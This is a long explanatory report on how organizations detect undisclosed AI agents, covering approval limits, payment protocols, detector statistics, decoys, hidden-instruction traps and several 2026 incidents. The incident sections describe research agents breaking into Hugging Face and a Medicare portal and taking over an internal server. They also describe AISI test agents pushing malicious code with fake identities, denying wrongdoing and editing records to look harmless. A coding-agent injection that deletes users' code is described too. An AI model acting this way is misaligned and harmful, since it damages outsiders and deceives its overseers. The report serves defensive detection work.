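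Finance systems restrict what each account can do, whoever is using it. For example, an approval limit caps the payment an employee can authorize. If the limit is $5,000, the employee can approve a $4,800 invoice, but a $9,600 invoice goes to a manager.

Splitting the larger invoice into two payments of $4,800 would avoid the manager's review. A company can find such cases by adding up payments to the same supplier over a few days and comparing the total with the limit. A total above the limit doesn't prove that an agent was involved, since a person might also split an invoice, and two legitimate deliveries in one week can produce the same pattern.

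Separation of duties is the rule that one party may not both request and approve a payment. The finance system usually enforces it by comparing account names. Suppose the clerk who enters invoices and the employee who approves them have both given the same agent access to their accounts:

| Time | Action | Account in the finance log | Who acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:12 | Entered invoice 2207 for payment | Clerk | Agent 7f3a |
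| 9:16 | Approved invoice 2207 | Employee 4821 | Agent 7f3a |

The two names differ, so the system accepts the payment. The two-person rule has still failed, because one agent performed both steps and perhaps neither person looked at the invoice. A false invoice that gets past the agent at 9:12 will probably get past it again at 9:16.

This could happen without anyone intending to evade the rule. A finance team might share an agent in a chat channel, where each member asks it to do their part of the work. South notes that the members can have different permissions and that no widely used protocol supports an agent shared this way.

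If delegation tokens name the agent as well as the person, the finance system can refuse an approval when the same agent acted for both the requester and the approver. It has to compare every agent in the chain, since a sub-agent might submit the approval. Two copies of one product, each working for a different person, would satisfy a rule that compares running copies, but both could make the same mistake or follow the same hidden instruction in a supplier's file. For large payments, requiring a person to make at least one of the two decisions avoids this problem.

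When the log contains only employees' names, an investigator can look for payments where the accounts that entered and approved the payment used the same device, network address or browser, especially if the approval followed within seconds. A match is only a reason to examine the device's records, because colleagues in one office often share a network address and people on a remote desktop may appear to use the same machine. A manager may also approve an invoice immediately if the clerk has just walked over to ask. The check would miss an agent that reached the two accounts from different computers, and its accuracy is not established.

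### What agent payment schemes record

Payment companies have started to record agents' involvement in purchases. Their schemes mainly protect the shopper, the merchant and the card issuer.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol helps merchants recognize agents that Visa has approved. According to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, the agent cryptographically signs its requests using the same internet standard as Web Bot Auth. The signed information can indicate that the agent is trying to view or buy a particular product, and it can help the merchant recognize the customer.

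Mastercard's Agent Pay gives agents payment credentials, called agentic tokens, that can carry limits on individual transactions. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) introduced an addition called Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google. It links the cardholder's identity, their instructions and the agent's dealings with the merchant in one tamper-resistant record. If the cardholder disputes a purchase, the parties can compare what the agent bought with what the cardholder had authorized.

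Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, records consent in two cryptographically signed documents. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy the items in a particular cart, and a Payment Mandate shows that it may pay for them. The procedure depends on whether the buyer is present:

- A buyer who is present sees the final cart and approves it on a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls.
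- A buyer who will be absent approves limits in advance, and that approval includes the agent's public key. The agent later signs the final purchase with its own key, and the other parties check that the purchase falls within the limits.

The final signature can show that an agent completed the purchase while the buyer was absent. AP2 also lets the other parties accept mandates on the authority of a trusted agent provider. In that case, the evidence of consent is only as reliable as the provider's procedure for obtaining that consent.

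A shared way to mark agents' card payments is still under discussion. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reported in October that EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, had proposed a system for registering and retrieving consumers' authorizations. EMVCo may also develop indicators that show when an agent took part in a transaction.

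None of this would establish who approved invoice 2207. AP2 has roles for the shopping agent, the provider of the payment credential, the merchant, the merchant's payment processor and the trusted surface, but it has no role for a second approver inside the buyer's company. One organization may perform all five roles. A valid mandate could show that the employee authorized a payment, but not that the payment was within the employee's limit or that someone else had requested it. A company that pays suppliers by bank transfer may never use a card scheme.

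This may change as agents start to pay more business invoices. PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026) describes Visa and Mastercard as competing to set the rules for authorizing such payments. AP2 already lets developers define new limits on what an agent may do, so a company could in principle require a second employee's signature. The company would still have to write that rule and make sure the systems that check the mandate enforce it.

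### Tracing the 9:16 approval

An investigator should retrieve the records of both the entry and the approval of invoice 2207, because the approval record alone isn't enough to determine whether one agent did both. The table lists the main records and the findings that would favor each explanation.

| Record to pull | Points to an agent | Points to a fixed script | Points to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
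| Finance log for the entry and approval | An agent's ID or application | A service account that runs a known rule | A confirmation on a separate device for this payment |
| Login server's records | A token issued to an agent shortly before 9:16 | A sign-in by a scheduled job | A new login by the employee just before the approval |
| Agent's log and laptop records | A call to approve invoice 2207 at 9:16:07 | A scheduled program running at 9:16 | Complete records showing no agent or script active |
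| Approvals just before and after | Uneven gaps, with different checks on each invoice | Identical steps and nearly equal gaps | Pauses, corrections and questions to colleagues |
| Purchase order and related ticket | Agent retrieved the order and wrote a comment about it | Same fields changed in a fixed order | Employee discussed the invoice before approving it |
| Audit record of the 9:11 email | An agent's application sent it during the same task | A mail rule or template produced it | Employee sent it from a phone |

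Some of these findings are stronger evidence than others. A request number that appears in both the finance log and the agent's log connects the agent directly to the approval. If the finance log instead shows a service account, the investigator can read the program's code or settings to see whether the decision to approve the invoice came from a fixed rule or a language model. The gaps between approvals matter mainly when neither kind of record is available.

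The best evidence that a person approved an invoice is a fresh confirmation of that invoice on the employee's phone, although the employee may not have checked it. An ordinary login is weaker evidence because a browser agent can act in the session afterward.

Suppose the finance log shows only the employee's normal browser session. The laptop's records show that a browser agent was open at 9:16, but the agent kept no log of its clicks. Exchange shows that the 9:11 email came from Outlook in the same browser, and a text detector gives the email a high score for AI-written text. This evidence is equally consistent with an agent doing both tasks and with an employee who asked the agent for a draft, then sent the email and approved the invoice by hand, so the investigator should record the approver as undetermined.

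The investigator may still be able to tell whether the two-person rule failed. If the agent's ID appears on the 9:12 entry and the clerk never opened the invoice, no clerk checked it before the approval. The company can then have someone compare the invoice with the purchase order, and hold the payment until they finish if it hasn't left the bank.

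## Checking a flag before acting on it

The chance that a flag is right depends on the detector and on how many agents use the system. Suppose a detector on the finance system flags 99% of agent sessions and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. The table shows the results for 100,000 sessions at two base rates.

| | Agents run 20% of sessions | Agents run 0.1% of sessions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agent sessions | 20,000 | 100 |
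| Agent sessions flagged | 19,800 | 99 |
| Human sessions flagged | 800 | 999 |
| Share of flags that are right | 96% | 9% |

The detector is equally good in both columns, but at the lower base rate people run 99,900 of the sessions, so a 1% error rate produces ten false flags for every correct one. This invented detector is better than many real ones. The best detector in the large test on GitHub commits was correct about one time in three, and the tests with near-perfect scores on browser sessions included too few people to rule out a false positive rate of several percent.

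Bayes' rule gives the same result without a table:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of a flag if an agent is acting, divided by the chance of a flag if a person is acting. Here it is 99% ÷ 1% = 99, so a flag multiplies the odds of an agent by 99. With a base rate of 0.1%, the odds rise from 1:999 to 99:999, or about 1:10, which is a probability of 9%. With a base rate of 20%, the odds rise from 1:4 to 99:4, which is a probability of 96%.

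Security staff had this problem long before AI agents. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small computer network that logs a million records a day, 20 of them from two attempted break-ins. Even a detector that caught all 20 would have to wrongly flag only about one record in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. With 100 false alarms a day, about 2% of alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected that by then nobody would respond to any of them.

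### Estimating the base rate

A company seldom knows its base rate, but it can estimate it from the share of sessions flagged if it has measured the detector's errors:

base rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

Correcting for false positives can matter a lot in online surveys. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Chen, Urminsky and colleagues, 2026) found that between 6% and 41% of respondents failed its tests for AI agents, depending on the platform. Of the people who took the tests in person, 2.4% also failed. If the tests caught every agent, about 3.7% of respondents on the platform with the 6% failure rate were agents, and almost four in ten flags there were false, compared with fewer than one in 20 on the platform with the 41% failure rate.

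A second study found far fewer agents. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, detected them in 11–16% of responses from Amazon's MTurk and in 1% or less on every other platform studied. The flagged MTurk responses looked more like the output of older scripts than of language models. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the detector flagged none of 124 surveys completed by people. By the 3 ÷ n rule, its false positive rate could still be up to 2.4%, so all the flags on the other platforms could be false. Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants, built the detector and funded the study, and outside researchers cannot test the tool.

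Little in either study applies to a finance department, whose staff have different reasons to use agents. A better starting point is the company's own inventory, combined with a trial in which the company knows who did the work.

### Adding a second signal

Suppose the investigator also finds that the pointer in a flagged session jumped straight to the "approve" button. This happens in 60% of agent sessions and 3% of human ones, so its likelihood ratio is 20. If the two signals are independent, the investigator can multiply the odds by 20. This raises them from 99:999 to 1,980:999, and the probability of an agent from 9% to about 66%.

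Independence here means that people the detector wrongly flags are no more likely than other people to show the second sign, and that flagged agents are no more likely than other agents to show it. That is doubtful. If the detector already uses pointer movement, it will tend to flag employees who work by keyboard or on a touchscreen, and their pointers may jump too. The next table starts from the 99 agent sessions and 999 human sessions that the detector flagged at the lower base rate, and assumes that 60% of those agent sessions show the second sign.

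| Wrongly flagged people who show the second sign | Agent sessions with both | Human sessions with both | Probability of an agent |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3% (independent) | 59 | 30 | 66% |
| 30% | 59 | 300 | 17% |
| 60% | 59 | 599 | 9% |

In the last row, the second sign is as common among the wrongly flagged people as among the agents, so it adds nothing.

Doctors have the same difficulty when they order one test after another. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) explains that requiring two positive results usually makes a diagnosis more reliable, but that the gain depends on how the tests' errors are related. Requiring both also lowers recall. In the example, the detector alone catches 99 of the 100 agents, but only 59 are caught when both signals are required.

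*Honey authenticity*, a paper on how laboratories should report tests for fake honey, recommends counting only one of two findings if they are probably strongly correlated and nobody has measured the correlation. For the invoice, that means treating pointer movement, typing speed and scrolling as one piece of evidence unless a trial has shown otherwise. A record from the laptop or the login server is a better second signal, because an employee's unusual way of using a mouse would not affect it.

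### Asking the account holder

The quickest check is often to ask the employee, by phone or in person. An email or chat message to the suspicious account is a poor substitute, because an agent with access to the account may write the answer.

If an account admits to being an AI agent, the admission is useful evidence, but a denial is worth almost nothing. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) told nine agents to pose as people and had each complete a survey 40 times. The survey included a question about the use of AI. One agent, built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, admitted using AI in 40% of its runs, and the other eight did so in 8% or fewer. Agents may also give false answers without being told to pose as people. In a July 2026 test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent denied wrongdoing when a GitHub user challenged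 its code, as iTnews reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The agent also edited its earlier activity to look harmless, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

People's answers are not fully reliable either. Rilla and colleagues note that fewer respondents disclose AI use when they expect others to judge them for it. Asking "How did you handle invoice 2207?" is likely to get a fuller answer than asking "Did you use an unapproved agent?" The investigator should save the relevant logs first, because asking alerts anyone who might delete them.

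The company can also require the employee to touch a security key or confirm the payment on a phone before the money leaves. This protects the payment whether or not the suspicion is right, but it can't show who clicked "approve" at 9:16, and the employee may confirm on an agent's behalf. A missing response can be more informative than a confirmation. If the session keeps approving invoices while nobody answers the prompt, the employee is probably not at the screen, though a script or a colleague could be approving them instead of an agent.

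### CAPTCHAs

Agents now solve many of the CAPTCHAs that websites use to keep bots out. In *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (March 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 56.8% and Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved 59.9%. A smaller open model solved 39.3% before special training and 84.2% after.

These rates understate the problem, because websites usually allow several attempts. *COGNITION* (2025) calculated that a model that solves a puzzle 60% of the time on one try will succeed within three tries more than 90% of the time. But the models in that study could almost never solve puzzles that involved counting dice or matching rotated objects.

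Puzzle designers have tried to build on such weaknesses. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) introduced puzzles that people could solve and that agents of early 2026 mostly failed. The agents often found the right part of the picture but then took the wrong action, such as pressing "submit" when they needed to drag or rotate something. A company can't count on this lasting, because much stronger models have appeared since. *HLL* (2026), a benchmark with ten families of puzzles, includes a setting in which the agent must both answer correctly and pass a check on its behavior while solving. That check relies on the same kind of behavioral evidence as browser sessions provide, and has the same problem with false flags.

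Agents also get past CAPTCHAs outside benchmarks. In AISI's test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed four while it registered accounts with internet services, iTnews reported.

Some checks score the session in the background instead of giving the visitor a puzzle. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 flagged two of the nine survey agents in every run and never flagged three others. Cloudflare's check at the survey's entrance stopped none of the nine, although it had kept out a tenth agent, Skyvern, in a pilot. The result of any of these checks is weak evidence of whether the visitor is a person or an agent. People fail them too, especially those who can't see the puzzle well, and an employee can solve a CAPTCHA and then let the agent continue.

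### Decoy records

A decoy record, or honeytoken, is a fake item that nobody has a reason to use. *PHANTOM* (2026) lists four established kinds: user accounts, files, database records and credentials. A finance department might add a fake supplier to its records or leave a false password in a configuration file, then investigate whenever someone opens or uses either one.

Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, tested decoys on small language models that were trying to export protected records from a mock server. In the first trial, the server also exposed a real key through a deliberate weakness. The agent took the real key and exported the records in six requests, without touching any of the decoys. Ghifiardi then replaced the real key with a fake one. In 19 of 20 sessions the agent used the fake key, and the server cut it off. No records got out in any of the 20 sessions, but the same was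 true of 20 sessions where Ghifiardi had removed the real key without adding a decoy. Removing the real key was therefore enough to protect the records in these tests, and adding the decoy also helped identify who was looking for a weakness.

Both lessons apply to a finance system, but with caution, because the models were small and the server was artificial. A decoy has to be somewhere the agent will look during its task. For example, an agent that clears this week's invoices has no reason to open a file called "old passwords".

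Using a decoy doesn't prove bad intent. In another of Ghifiardi's trials, a legitimate agent already had the correct key in its instructions but chose the fake one it found and lost its access. Using a decoy also doesn't prove that an agent was involved. A curious employee, an auditor or a backup program might open a fake file, and Google Drive can log access to files that nobody chose to open.

A decoy meant to separate agents from people has to be something only software perceives. Rilla and colleagues put a fully transparent checkbox on a survey page. People couldn't see it, but agents that read the page's code could tick it. Browser Use ticked it in every run, GPT-4o in 80% and ChatGPT's agent in 3%. This was the hardest check for the agents to pass, yet it would have missed ChatGPT's agent almost every time. A screen reader may also announce a transparent checkbox to a blind employee,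 who could tick it in good faith.

### Hidden instructions

A hidden instruction is a prompt injection that a defender uses as a test. The defender places text where an agent will read it and asks for a harmless action that a person would be unlikely to take.

In an early example, *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) of the AI risk group Palisade Research set up servers that looked easy to break into. The login message asked any language model reading it to enter a meaningless command. Further messages asked for something that required understanding, such as the first US president's name. The researchers also timed the replies. Their own test agents usually answered within 1.7 seconds, and so did most ordinary attack programs. A fast reply therefore ruled out a person but not a simple script, so they relied on a sensible reply to rule out the script.

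In about three months, the servers recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight possible agents. One of the eight often took more than ten seconds between commands and was probably a person who had read and followed the note.

Since then, developers have trained models to resist injected instructions. In the survey experiment, the researchers told the agents to ignore embedded commands, as someone hiding an agent might. One instruction, hidden in a box too small to display it, still worked in every run on the five agents that used an open-source browser extension, but never on the four fully commercial ones. Instructions outside the visible page never worked on any agent.

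Attackers' agents can also learn to spot a trap. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack agent that recognized 97% of common decoy servers when its instructions listed the clues and 19% when they didn't. The paper's own traps don't use hidden instructions. A fake service might release a password only after the visitor writes a short record explaining the change, which gives the defender text to compare with samples from known models. Another trap hands out a fake password. Some agent software masks passwords before the model reads them, so if the visitor tries to log in with the masked version, the defender learns which software it may be using.

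These traps identified the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time and the right agent software out of four 92% of the time. The written records still helped when the researchers told agents to give a false name. These figures measure how well the traps tell agents apart, so the traps would help a company identify which agent it is dealing with once it knows that it is dealing with one.

Many ordinary agents still follow instructions they find in documents. Glama's *Open Source Has a Bot Problem* (2026) describes a maintainer whose popular GitHub project sometimes received 50 or more pull requests a day. The maintainer added a note to the contribution guide, promising automated agents faster handling if they put three robot emoji in the title. In the next 24 hours, 21 of 40 new pull requests had the emoji. The maintainer judged that another eight came from agents. If so, agents followed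 the note in 21 of 29 pull requests, or 72%. But the note was visible to everyone, so a person could also have added the emoji to get faster handling.

The organizers of ICML, a machine learning conference, used a more careful design. Its reviewers had each agreed to one of two policies, one of which banned language models altogether. Each paper's PDF contained an invisible instruction to include two particular phrases in the review (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). The organizers drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of picking any given pair was below one in ten billion. In tests beforehand, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. The organizers found 795 reviews that broke the ban, about 1% of all reviews, and a person checked each one, partly to exclude reviewers who had merely mentioned the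 hidden text.

Following a hidden instruction is much stronger evidence of an agent than not following it is of a person. Suppose agents follow the instruction 80% of the time, and one person in 10,000 does the same thing by chance. The likelihood ratio is then 8,000, so a response that follows the instruction raises the probability of an agent from 0.1% to 89%. If the response doesn't follow it, the odds of an agent fall only to about a fifth of what they were.

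Even a clear hit shows only that a model read the document. An ICML reviewer could paste the PDF into a chatbot and copy its answer without using an agent.

The requested action also has to be harmless. A company could ask for a reference code in a comment, but not for a change to an amount. Snyk's *Protestware by open source maintainer to hinder agentic coding* (2026) describes how the maintainer of jqwik, a tool for testing Java programs, released a version in May 2026 with a hidden instruction telling coding agents to delete their users' jqwik tests and code. The people most at risk were developers who used an agent openly. Some defenders use hidden text to stop an attack. SANS, a security training company, describes tests in which text inside decoy passwords cut attacking agents' average success at taking over an account from 57% to 5%. Such text may suit a decoy that only intruders reach,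 but it doesn't belong in an invoice that an employee's agent might process.

Hidden instructions will probably become less useful for detecting AI agents inside companies. A company that wants its approved agents to ignore commands in suppliers' files can't also expect agents to reveal themselves by obeying such commands.

### Proof that a person holds the account

A personhood credential digitally proves that its holder is a real person without revealing who they are. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, proposed it to distinguish people from AI online while protecting their privacy. An issuer, such as a government office, first checks that an applicant is a person who doesn't already have one of its credentials. The person then keeps the credential on their phone. When a website requests proof, the phone shows cryptographically that it holds a valid credential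 and creates a separate pseudonym for that site. The site can limit each person to one account, but its operator can't learn the person's name or match the pseudonym with the one used on another site.

This helps most against someone who uses agents to pose as hundreds of people, because each false person would need a credential. It is much less useful for showing who performed a particular action. The issuer checked the person when they applied, and the website checks the credential when the account opens or the user signs in. After that, the person can hand the session to an agent, just as the employee did after touching the security key at 8:55. People can also lend or sell their credentials.

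A personhood credential would be almost no help in checking the 9:16 approval. The company already knows that the account belongs to a real employee and needs to find out whether that employee made the decision.

### Matching the response to the evidence

A 9% chance that an agent acted can justify a phone call and still be far too low for a suspension. One way to set the limits is to compare the costs of the two possible errors. A step is worth taking when:

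odds that an agent acted > cost of acting wrongly ÷ cost of wrongly holding back

Suppose an unreviewed agent approval costs the company $200 on average, because a few of the invoices are false. If a needless phone call costs $10, the call is worthwhile at odds above 1 to 20, or a probability of about 5%. The threshold rises to 20% for holding a payment, if wrongly holding it costs $50, and to 96% for suspending an employee, if a wrongful suspension costs $5,000. The single flag at 9% therefore justifies the call, and the two independent signals at 66% justify holding the payment, but neither justifies a suspension.

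More serious responses to a flag require more direct evidence. The decision to act against an employee can't rest on financial considerations alone. Even certainty that an agent acted wouldn't show that the employee broke a rule, since a manager may have approved the agent.

| Response | Evidence it needs | Cost if a person did the work | Cost of holding back if an agent did it |
|---|---|---|---|
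| Ask for an explanation | One flag, after ruling out macros, scheduled jobs and assistive tools | A short conversation and some goodwill | The agent stays undisclosed |
| Hold the payment until a live confirmation | Two signals with different causes, or one flag on a large payment | A late payment | Money leaves without anyone having read the invoice |
| End the session or cancel a token for a short time | Evidence from that session, such as a used decoy or an agent's log entry | Interrupted work | More actions by an agent that may be following a false instruction |
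| Suspend the account | Logs linking an agent to the action, a rule that it broke, and the employee's answer | Lost work and a damaged reputation | Continued misuse after milder steps have failed |

If an account is sending money to a false supplier, the company can block the account first and investigate afterward. It should record this as an emergency measure, not as a finding against the employee. Temporary measures that affect only one session or program limit the damage from a mistake. In one of Ghifiardi's trials, an alert from a decoy led the server to block the attacking program within about 0.3 seconds, while a legitimate program completed all 100 of its requests. The blocks lasted 15 minutes. Ghifiardi recommends such reversible responses because a legitimate agent may also trigger the decoy.

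ICML's penalties also rose with the evidence and the reviewer's role. The organizers deleted every review that broke the ban. They removed 51 reviewers who had broken it in more than half of their reviews from the pool. They rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewer, usually one of the paper's authors, had broken the ban. Agarwal and colleagues stress that they were not judging anyone's intentions. The organizers could act firmly because the reviewers had explicitly agreed to the rule, the test rarely produced a match by chance, and a person had checked each case. A company that relies on typing speed and an unclear AI policy has none of these advantages.

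Employees need a way to appeal any action that goes beyond asking them for an explanation. Someone who did not make the original decision should hear the appeal. The employee should see which session and which signals led to the decision, because they can't respond to a bare statement that "the system detected AI." They might then show that they used dictation software, that the message was a saved reply, or that their manager had approved the agent. If the appeal succeeds, the company should restore access, correct the record, and rule out the same explanation before flagging that person again.

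Successful appeals reveal some of the detector's mistakes, but not all, because some people will accept a wrong decision to avoid trouble. To measure precision, the company has to investigate a random sample of flags, including those nobody contested. It also needs to investigate a random sample of sessions without flags, since an agent the detector missed will never appear among the appeals.

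## How agents were recognized in the incidents of 2026

Three security incidents in the summer of 2026 show how people recognized undisclosed agents outside detection experiments. In each, an AI developer or a government institute was running agents for its own research, and the agents acted against outsiders who didn't know about them. The targets were Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and datasets; the maintainer of an open-source project on GitHub; and a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance.

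### Hugging Face finds an agent

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face announced that an intruder had entered some of its internal systems and that an AI agent had carried out the attack from start to finish. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the discovery to software that collects security warnings from across the company and uses a language model to separate the serious from the routine. The software flagged the intrusion because several signals fitted together.

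This software looks for intruders of any kind, so the alarm did not depend on whether a person or an agent was behind the activity. The first command ran on Hugging Face's servers on Saturday, July 11, according to OpenAI's later technical report. Hugging Face cut off the intruder's network access on Monday. Between those days, several security tools registered the activity, but nothing combined their warnings or raised their priority in time, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's findings by the IT company noze. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

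Hugging Face had several reasons to think the intruder was an agent. It had taken many thousands of actions from many short-lived computing environments, using software that seemed to come from a framework for AI security research. The number of actions alone would be weak evidence, since a conventional attack program can also act thousands of times. The framework was a more specific clue, but the company said only that the software "appeared" to be built on one.

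Later findings strengthened the case that the intruder was an AI agent. Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the intruder's actions failed. It kept replacing failed approaches with new ones, whereas a fixed script would more likely have repeated itself or stopped. One of the investigators noticed that the intruder had made every potentially destructive request to the cloud service in a test mode, which simulates the result without changing anything. A careful person might do the same, but probably not so consistently over several days.

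### Reconstructing 17,600 actions

On July 27, Hugging Face published a longer account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The company's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. These came mainly from logs the agent had left on an outside computer it was using as a base, according to the summary that Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. The investigators then matched the actions with Hugging Face's own logs.

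Without the agent's logs, the reconstruction would have been much less complete. By noze's count, 4,914 of the agent's actions (28%) took place on July 9 and 10, before it had run anything on Hugging Face's servers. Many of those actions probably left no trace in Hugging Face's own records. The agent had also encoded much of its traffic. A plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the passwords and keys that investigators recovered after decoding the traffic.

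Hugging Face used language models to read the log entries because there were too many to read by hand. This took hours instead of the usual days. The company first tried commercial models from Anthropic, but they refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator studying an attack from someone planning one. It then switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers, so it also did not have to send the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company. An organization that expects to investigate agents this way should check beforehand that its chosen model will do the work.

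Account names were little help in recognizing OpenAI's agents because, as OpenAI reports, they used tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed on the internet, including 14 that one agent found on July 10. OpenAI's agents had also used exposed tokens in May, when they created a repository on Hugging Face during unrelated research. The July 16 disclosure does not mention the May activity, and OpenAI found no evidence connecting it to the later intrusion.

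### How OpenAI learned that the agents were its own

When Hugging Face announced the intrusion, it did not know which model had powered the agent. It thought the agent might have used either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open model running on the attacker's own computers. Hugging Face learned the answer four days later, when it compared evidence with OpenAI.

1. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its data. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to July 16, based on a talk by OpenAI.)
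2. On July 19, a security tool at OpenAI raised an alert about unusual account activity in the company's research systems. Staff traced it to a test of how well models could attack software, but saw no connection with Hugging Face.
3. On July 20, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another online service. They asked Hugging Face to replace them and learned that it had already replaced two of them after the intrusion.
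4. Hugging Face also told OpenAI that the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server had appeared in its own investigation. OpenAI announced its models' involvement the next day.

The shared credentials alone would not have been conclusive, because several intruders can find the same leaked password. The storage account and the server name made coincidence very unlikely. Hugging Face had not named OpenAI in its disclosure, so before July 20 it either had not found the server name or could not identify the operator from it.

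OpenAI had early signs of the problem and acknowledges that some of them could have led to an earlier response. On June 27, a security tool detected one of its agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to the same kind of test and found that agents were leaving messages for one another on an internal server, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. After a second alert on July 5, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the server. Staff took the server offline and made repairs. Tests resumed on July 7, and agents reached the internet again the next day. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how significant the messages were.

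In late July, Forlini noted that more OpenAI models might have been involved than the two the company had mentioned. According to OpenAI's later report, there were only two. A research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released in July, carried out some of it.

Other evidence took longer to emerge. On September 25, outside researchers published Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*. They had decoded more than 80,000 pieces of code that the agents had left on a public link-shortening site, and they estimated that there were about 700 agents. Hugging Face confirmed that the code matched its own evidence. It said it already had copies but had not known about the list of links, which had been public for more than two months.

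The researchers' figures and Hugging Face's measure different things, since an agent could take several actions with one piece of code or store code that it never ran. Even the number of agents depends on what counts as one agent. Hugging Face described a single agent moving through its systems, while OpenAI described many agents that worked in separate test runs and shared what they found.

Three of the researchers had their own reason to look, because they learned on September 11 that OpenAI's agents had tried to use their startup's product in June. OpenAI had separately reported that its models broke into four accounts at four other services, and said it would notify the owners.

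### The UK AI Security Institute

On the morning of July 28, the security team at the UK's AI Security Institute noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The institute was testing how well AI agents could attack simulated networks. It had given the agents internet access and turned off some of the models' usual safeguards.

AISI already knew that an agent was running on that system, so it only had to find out what the agent had done. Staff began reviewing its activity within minutes and found that it had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub. Within about an hour of the alert, they had stopped every run and isolated the machines.

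They then searched the records of all 122 runs, using software and expert readers. In ten runs, they found 19 actions that went beyond the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The earliest was on July 25, three days before the alarm.

Staff found one run through its Tor traffic and the other nine through the records. AISI says its security team caught the traffic through general monitoring, because nobody had set up real-time monitoring of the agents' actions. The traffic might not have stood out if the agent had reached GitHub over an ordinary connection, since AISI allowed its agents to use the internet.

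People outside the institute had much less evidence. The project's maintainer could see the proposed code, the accounts that supported it and the messages those accounts sent. The agent had created several false identities to press for approval, but the maintainer still refused the code. A member of the public also suspected the code and opened it in an isolated environment designed for dangerous software.

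AISI does not report that either of them knew an agent was involved. It gives some of the credit to "caution around AI-generated code", so at least one of them may have suspected that a model had written the code. But the maintainer could see that the code was unsafe without knowing who or what had written it, and this was a much better test than counting the accounts in favor.

GitHub would normally have had more evidence than the maintainer, such as the network addresses behind each account and the time of each registration. GitHub could have used this evidence to link the false identities to one another, though not to AISI if the agent registered them through Tor. It is unclear whether GitHub noticed anything at the time. AISI told GitHub about the activity before publishing its report, and GitHub confirmed that some of it had broken the site's rules. The two organizations then removed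 what the agent had left behind and informed the users it had contacted.

In its first report, AISI could not determine when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. In October, the institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that when it replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make an attack less likely. A mistaken belief that the target was fictional therefore does not seem to fully explain the original behavior.

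### The Australian Medicare portal

OpenAI found the breach of Services Australia's statistics portal in old records almost two months after it happened. The agency, which runs Medicare, had not detected it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November.

| Date in Australia | Event |
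|---|---|
| June 19 | An OpenAI agent researching medical spending breaks into the portal |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team documents the breach |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| September 11 | Services Australia's security staff see the email |
| September 15 | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability |

The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get unpublished data from another Australian health agency, then turned to the Medicare portal. OpenAI discovered this during a retrospective review that covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

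OpenAI sent the email to an address that Services Australia provides for security tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day, and almost 36 hours passed before they saw the message. The prime minister's office and the country's cyber security coordinator learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

In this case, the email immediately showed that an agent had acted and whose it was. The portal's records would have been a poor place to start, because the agent had not needed an account or password and there was no employee to question or token to trace.

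By September 15, Services Australia had confirmed that the vulnerability existed. This made OpenAI's account more credible, but to establish what the agent had read, Services Australia still needed either its own logs from June or the supporting evidence that OpenAI had offered in its email. An organization that deletes such logs after 60 days would have had to rely entirely on OpenAI.

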